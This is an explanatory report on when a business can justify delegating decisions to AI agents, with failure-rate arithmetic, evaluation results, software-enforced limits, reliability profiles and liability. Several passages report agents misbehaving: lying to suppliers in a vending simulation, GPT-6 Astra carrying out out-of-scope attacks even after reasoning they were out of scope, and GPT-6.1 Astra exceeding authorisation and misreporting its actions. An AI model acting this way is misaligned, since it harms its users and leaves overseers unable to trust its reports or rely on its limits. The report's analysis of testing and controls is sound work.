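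*GraphACM* (2026) measured how similar an agent's actions were across ten runs of a task. Similarity predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 for the agent's stated confidence, but it worked less well for online shopping than for the other tasks. The test counted a task as a success if at least half of the runs solved it, so the result shows how well similarity identifies tasks an agent usually solves, not which attempts failed. Li and colleagues found that stated confidence was usually a better predictor than disagreement between eight runs, so neither signal is always better.

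Disagreement is a stronger reason to doubt an agent than agreement is to trust it. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) found that failed runs often repeat the same unsuccessful behaviour. Agreement is least useful when an agent has a default strategy. Ten copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite would almost always agree to pay the fair share in the collective-risk game, even when the risk was too low to justify it. Asking different models doesn't necessarily help either. In 87% of cases, Kaddour and colleagues' three models agreed before the programming task on whether the agent would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

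An agent's stated confidence is easy to collect, and low confidence is worth acting on, especially at the end of a task whose answer the agent can check. The shop should not rely on high confidence to approve a decision until it has compared the agent's stated confidence with actual results. Even then, a company that earns money from each delegated task may have a reason to inflate the confidence its agent reports.

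Results come too late to prevent a bad decision, but they show whether the agent's confidence is accurate. For example, an agent might claim 90% confidence in each of 30 independent sales. If that figure is accurate, there is less than a 3% chance that seven or more will fail, so seven failures would be a good reason to stop relying on the agent's figures. The agent must record its confidence before each sale ends. It should also record what it would have done in the cases it hands over, or the owner will never learn which handovers were unnecessary.

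## How can this evidence justify or limit delegation?

An agent saves its user time but may make more mistakes than the user would. Delegating a decision pays on average if

saving per decision > (agent's failure rate − user's failure rate) × cost of a failure.

In the handover rule's example, judging an offer takes $5 of the bicycle shop owner's time, and an error costs $200. The agent can fail up to 5/200 = 2.5 percentage points more often than the owner and still be worth using. If the owner would never make a mistake, the agent's failure rate must be below 2.5%. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 3/0.025 = 120 representative runs without a failure.

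The owner probably does make mistakes. If he gets 4% of these decisions wrong, the agent can get up to 6.5% wrong, and about 46 runs without a mistake are enough. But few shops count their own mistakes, and a count may give only a rough estimate. An owner who finds four bad decisions among his last 100 can conclude only that his true error rate is probably between 1% and 10%.

The savings also have to cover the cost of the test. If checking each of the 120 runs takes $5 of the owner's time, the test costs $600. Suppose the owner makes no mistakes and the agent fails 0.5% of the time. Its failures then cost $1 per decision on average, which leaves a gain of $4, so the shop recovers the $600 after 150 decisions. At one sale a week, that takes almost three years, and the agent's developer will probably have replaced the model by then. Testing makes more sense when many users can share the results.

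### How a rare large loss changes the answer

Suppose delegating saves a shop $5 per sale before errors, and the agent mishandles 1% of sales at a cost of $200 each. The errors cost $2 per sale on average, so the shop still gains $3 per sale by delegating. Now suppose that in one sale out of 2,000, a swindler also persuades the agent to send him $20,000 from the shop's account. This adds $20,000/2,000 = $10 to the average cost per sale and turns the $3 gain into a $7 loss. A test of 120 sales would have a 94% chance of including no such theft.

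The evidence a user needs grows in proportion to how much the agent can lose. The next table assumes a saving of $5, a user who makes no mistakes, and that every failure costs the maximum.

| Most the agent can lose on one decision | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean runs needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 10% | 30 |
| $200 | 2.5% | 120 |
| $2,000 | 0.25% | 1,200 |
| $20,000 | 0.025% | 12,000 |

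If software stops the agent from losing more than $200 on a decision, the shop can therefore do without almost 12,000 test runs.

Large, rare losses seem to be typical of agents. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a review of how engineers' methods for testing machines apply to AI, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) note that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic. In the example, $10 of the $12 average loss comes from one sale in 2,000, so a small test would miss most of the risk. If losing $20,000 would close the shop, even the correct average understates the harm.

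### Better than whom?

In the economics paper *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect people to use agents either when they would decide badly themselves or when an agent can make a similar or somewhat worse decision with far less effort. Delegating can therefore make sense even if the agent makes more mistakes than the user would, provided it saves enough effort.

AI agents can also be compared with the human agents people already hire, who charge fees and make mistakes. Suppose a human broker charges $15 to sell a bicycle and mishandles 3% of sales, while an AI agent charges $1 and mishandles 5%. If each mishandled sale loses the user $200, the AI agent's extra mistakes cost an average of $4 per sale (2% × $200). Its lower fee saves $14, so the user is $10 better off per sale on average.

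Sometimes nobody will do the work if an agent doesn't. The owner doesn't haggle over every box of brake pads, because the discount is worth less than his time. Shahidi and colleagues think that having AI agents do such work may matter more than having them replace human agents. An agent that saves a dollar on half of the orders is worth having if the worst it can do is fail to get a discount.

Drawing on reliability engineering, Pan and colleagues argue that a claim of reliability is meaningless without a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. They recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, but giving the agent no more authority than untrusted software.

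Most of this disagreement disappears once the stakes are clear. If the agent can lose at most $50, 30 clean runs are enough to support the economists' case. If it can lose $20,000, a user will probably never have enough representative tests, and the engineers are right to object. Shahidi and colleagues set the engineering problems aside, so their argument can't establish that today's agents fail rarely enough. They also leave open whether agents will make people better off overall. But while the owner waits for proof, he keeps spending $5 of his time on each decision.

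### From a test result to a real sale

A clean test record justifies delegation only if the test measured what the user cares about. In the simulated vending business, some agents raised their scores by lying to suppliers, which a real owner might not want. Some tasks are also easier to score than others. Shahidi and colleagues point out that a home seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, whereas a buyer may care about dozens of things, from the commute to the school. A test that scores only the price would therefore cover much more of what the seller wants than of what the buyer wants.

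Even tests of the same skill can rank models differently. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether models exceed their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the opposite order in simulated cyberattacks. Astra completed an unauthorised attack through other developers' software in 29.2% of runs, and Sol did so in 6.3%.

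AISI turned off OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the models may have behaved differently because they recognised that they were in a simulation. AISI also counted completed attacks, so Astra's higher rate may partly reflect greater skill. Still, a user who had seen only OpenAI's test would have expected Astra to do better in AISI's test.

The agent in use must also be the one that passed the test. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for banks, treats the model as only one part of what a company has to test, along with the software around it, its tools, its instructions and its access rights. An agent that could only read the shop's records during a test poses a different risk once it has the password to the bank account.

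An agent's failure rate could rise even if the agent itself does not change, because the people and firms it deals with may behave differently. Shahidi and colleagues expect more attempts to exploit agents as agents handle more business, and they think firms may deliberately make their prices harder to compare.

Finally, many users' agents may fail together. Suppose 1,000 shops use the same agent, and each shop's agent fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, about ten shops have a failure on a typical day, and the number almost never reaches 30. But if all the failures have a common cause, such as a price format that the model misreads, all 1,000 shops fail on the same day, about once every 100 days. If each failure costs $200, the losses on that day total $200,000. Each shop's average loss is the same in both cases, but an insurer or marketplace that covers the losses would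 need far more money in reserve if the failures have a common cause.

Having one agent check another is also less useful when they share weaknesses. If an agent gets 5% of decisions wrong and a second agent misses 5% of those errors, 0.25% of decisions remain wrong. If the second agent runs on the same model and misses 60% of the errors, 3% remain wrong. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and warn against simply multiplying their failure rates.

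Doubts about whether a test carries over can outweigh the test result itself. Suppose the agent failed 1% of test sales, and the owner is 80% sure that real sales will be similar. If they are not, he expects a failure rate of 10%. His overall estimate is then

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%,

which is above the 2.5% limit. Running the same test again won't remove the doubt, so he would learn more from a different one, such as a random sample of last year's real enquiries.

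### Limits that software can enforce

Limiting what an agent can do reduces the damage when a test was misleading. Hsu and colleagues list 55 controls but don't measure how much each one reduces losses, so most of the evidence has to come from the experiments and trials.

A spending cap works whatever the agent decides, if separate software enforces it. In the football betting benchmark, a cap would have stopped Kimi from staking 98% of its money on one match. But a cap on each decision doesn't cap the total loss. Prediction Arena limited how much a model could put into one market, and Grok 4.20 still lost money quickly when several related bets failed together. An agent limited to $200 per payment can spend $10,000 in a day by making 50 payments, so the shop also needs a daily or weekly limit.

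Giving the agent a narrow task makes it easier to find representative test cases, but instructions alone don't keep an agent within that task. In AISI's simulations, Astra sometimes continued an attack even though its instructions ruled out any target not on the list. It sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway. The shop should therefore withhold the bank account password rather than rely on telling its agent to leave the account alone.

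Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, largely by how hard they are to undo, from internal notes, which are reversible, to money transfers, which are not. Restricting an agent to reversible actions prevents losses only if someone notices a mistake in time to undo it. If the owner has to review every sale to find the bad ones, he loses the time that delegation was supposed to save. The right to cancel a sale is most useful for mistakes that come to light without a review, such as when a buyer complains that he got the wrong bicycle.

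The best direct evidence supports leaving calculations to a standard algorithm, because researchers have compared agents with such algorithms. Thompson sampling did better than a language model at choosing which model should play, partly because it cost less to run, and a program with fixed rules beat most of the agents in AutoVend. The agent should not be able to skip the algorithm, since one of the betting agents never used the staking rule it had programmed.

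### Approval and trial periods

An owner who can't check every decision might approve only the expensive ones. Approval is worth his time if

agent's failure rate × share of failures he catches × cost of a failure > cost of approving.

Suppose the agent fails 2.5% of the time and reviewing a decision takes $5 of the owner's time. If he catches every failure, he should review any decision that could cost him more than $200. If he catches only 39%, the share of silent faults that programmers fixed in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, review is worthwhile only for decisions that could cost him more than $5/(0.025 × 0.39), or about $513. A careless reviewer therefore gains less from reviewing more decisions than from lowering the agent's spending cap.

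Hsu and colleagues propose measuring how carefully people review proposals. A company would occasionally mix wrong but harmless proposals in with the real ones, block them from taking effect, and count how many the reviewer catches. They also suggest recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. They don't yet know whether such tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work.

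A trial period mainly reveals frequent failures. If the agent makes one sale a week and has no failures in twelve weeks, its failure rate could still be as high as 22%. A short trial can also favour the wrong agent, as in Prediction Arena, where the models' ranking nearly reversed in the later weeks. But a trial can uncover problems that nobody thought to test for, as when Anthropic's employees talked its shop agent into selling metal cubes at a loss. The shop could start with a low limit and raise it gradually. With the figures above, 30 sales without a failure would justify a limit of $50, and 120 would justify $200.

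The shop has to count all its sales during the trial as well as its failures, because ten failures would be a 10% failure rate in 100 sales but a 0.1% rate in 10,000. Clusters of failures can also create an apparent trend. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions on which self-driving cars from four companies left autonomous mode on Californian roads. Waymo's rate per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but once the researchers allowed for clustering, they could no longer distinguish the decline from chance. They could still do so for the declines at two other companies, Cruise and Pony AI.

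### The update that OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model tended to exceed its authorisation without checking back, and sometimes misreported its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on telling users what it had done.

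According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model had improved in other ways: it was better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing one. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within limits. The bicycle shop wants an agent that keeps looking for a buyer after three refusals but stops negotiating when the owner tells it to. The update would have scored better on a test that measured only completed tasks.

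Misreporting weakens every other safeguard, because a user may learn about failures only from the agent. If an agent fails on 5% of a shop's sales but reports only half of those failures, the shop's records will show a failure rate of 2.5%. If the shop accepts a rate of up to 2.5%, the agent will appear to meet that limit while failing twice as often as it allows.

OpenAI's decision to pause the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that an update can make a model both more capable and less reliable, and that a developer can detect this before release. It is much weaker evidence that released models are safe to trust, because OpenAI designed the tests and decided what counted as passing. Neither Rai nor Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* gives any failure rates, so users can't compare them with the rate they would accept. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra went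 through an evaluation that could have blocked even its internal use, yet AISI saw that model attack targets outside its scope.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model's documents and spreadsheets follow users' directions more closely. Following directions in a document is a different skill from asking before taking an unauthorised action. A shop that switches to the new model should repeat its tests with the same instructions and access rights the agent will have in use.

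### Reliability profiles

Hsu and colleagues want companies to state what an agent may do, and how they know it is reliable, in a standard document called a reliability profile. Their September 2026 working draft comes mainly from MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. Mike Hsu, the lead author, is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks.

A profile claims that an agent works reliably with a stated degree of autonomy, in a stated setting, for stated actions and under stated controls. The draft has five degrees of autonomy, shown here with examples from the bicycle shop:

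| Tier | What the agent does | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Only reads or suggests | Suggests a price |
| T1 | Helps with single steps when asked | Drafts a reply for the owner to send |
| T2 | Does several steps, but a person approves each important one | Negotiates, then asks before accepting |
| T3 | Does the whole task and asks for help when unsure | Sells, but passes on unusual offers |
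| T4 | Acts without approval, within limits that software enforces | Sells alone above a minimum price |

The tier depends on what people actually do. If the records show that the owner approves every offer within seconds, the profile classifies the agent as T3, even if its settings require his approval.

There are three levels of evidence. At level 1, the company compiles the profile from its own documents and settings without running the agent. At level 2, it tests the agent in its own environment. At level 3, a qualified outsider runs the tests. Each of the four parts of the claim gets its own level, and the overall level is the lowest of the four, so strong evidence about an agent's controls can't make up for weak evidence about its autonomy. An agent that fails a minimum safety requirement gets no profile, however good its average results are.

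A profile also expires; in the draft's two examples, it is valid for one month or until the model, tools or controls change materially. Pan and colleagues likewise recommend retesting whatever a change affects.

Written limits like these would make it easier to see what a user has delegated, but the categories may not always fit. The draft classes messages to customers separately from financial transactions. When Meta's agent sold a keyboard in Toronto, it could accept an offer just by sending a message. A profile that allowed messages and prohibited sales would therefore have let the sale through, unless the software also checked what each message said.

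An agent can also decide badly while staying within its limits. Hsu and colleagues define reliability as assurance that an agent stays within its intended bounds. An agent that always accepts the first offer above the minimum price never breaks a rule, but it costs its user money. Tests at levels 2 and 3 check whether the work is correct, but the draft doesn't specify how many runs they need. If the shop needed 120 clean runs every month, testing would take far more of its time than delegation saved. A bank whose agent makes thousands of similar decisions could justify that much testing.

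Nobody knows yet whether profiles would prevent losses. Hsu and colleagues ask whether different reviewers would classify the same agent the same way, and which measurements predict real incidents. They also acknowledge that companies have an incentive to describe their agents favourably.

### Rules and liability

Hsu and colleagues consider existing rules too general to establish whether a particular agent is reliable. The voluntary risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, contains no metric or threshold. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but doesn't define degrees of autonomy. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers how a company manages AI, not how any one agent behaves. US banking regulators left agents out of their April 2026 guidance on model risk and referred banks to the banks' own wider risk management.

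Some newer work deals with agents directly. In July 2026, Singapore's monetary authority and industry partners published a design in which software checks an agent's identity, authority and risk limits before each action. NIST is working on how agents can prove who they are and whom they act for. Such proof would help a dealer confirm that an agent may sell on the shop's behalf, but it wouldn't show whether the agent will sell at a sensible price.

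If an agent causes a loss, it is often unclear who has to pay, and Shahidi and colleagues describe the question as contested. The law could hold a person responsible for delegating to or relying on an agent carelessly, or it could make the company that developed or deployed the agent pay regardless of fault. The EU's 2024 product liability directive extends liability for defective products to software and its updates. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so a user whose agent paid too much for something would probably have to rely on other laws.

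A business may also have to answer for what its agent tells customers. Pan and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. In 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate him. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it suggests that the bicycle shop couldn't escape responsibility by blaming its agent for a false description.

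Liability also affects how much people delegate. If a marketplace refunds $160 of every $200 loss, each failure costs the owner only $40, so his $5 saving justifies an increase in the failure rate of up to 12.5 percentage points, rather than 2.5. He could sensibly use a much less reliable agent because the marketplace would pay for most of each loss.

A provider that had to pay for its agent's failures would have a reason to improve the agent. Suppose 10,000 shops each delegate 50 decisions a year. Cutting the failure rate by one percentage point would prevent 5,000 failures and save the provider $1 million a year, enough to fund far more testing than any one shop could afford. But the provider might raise its prices or refuse risky tasks, and users who bear none of the losses have less reason to write careful instructions.
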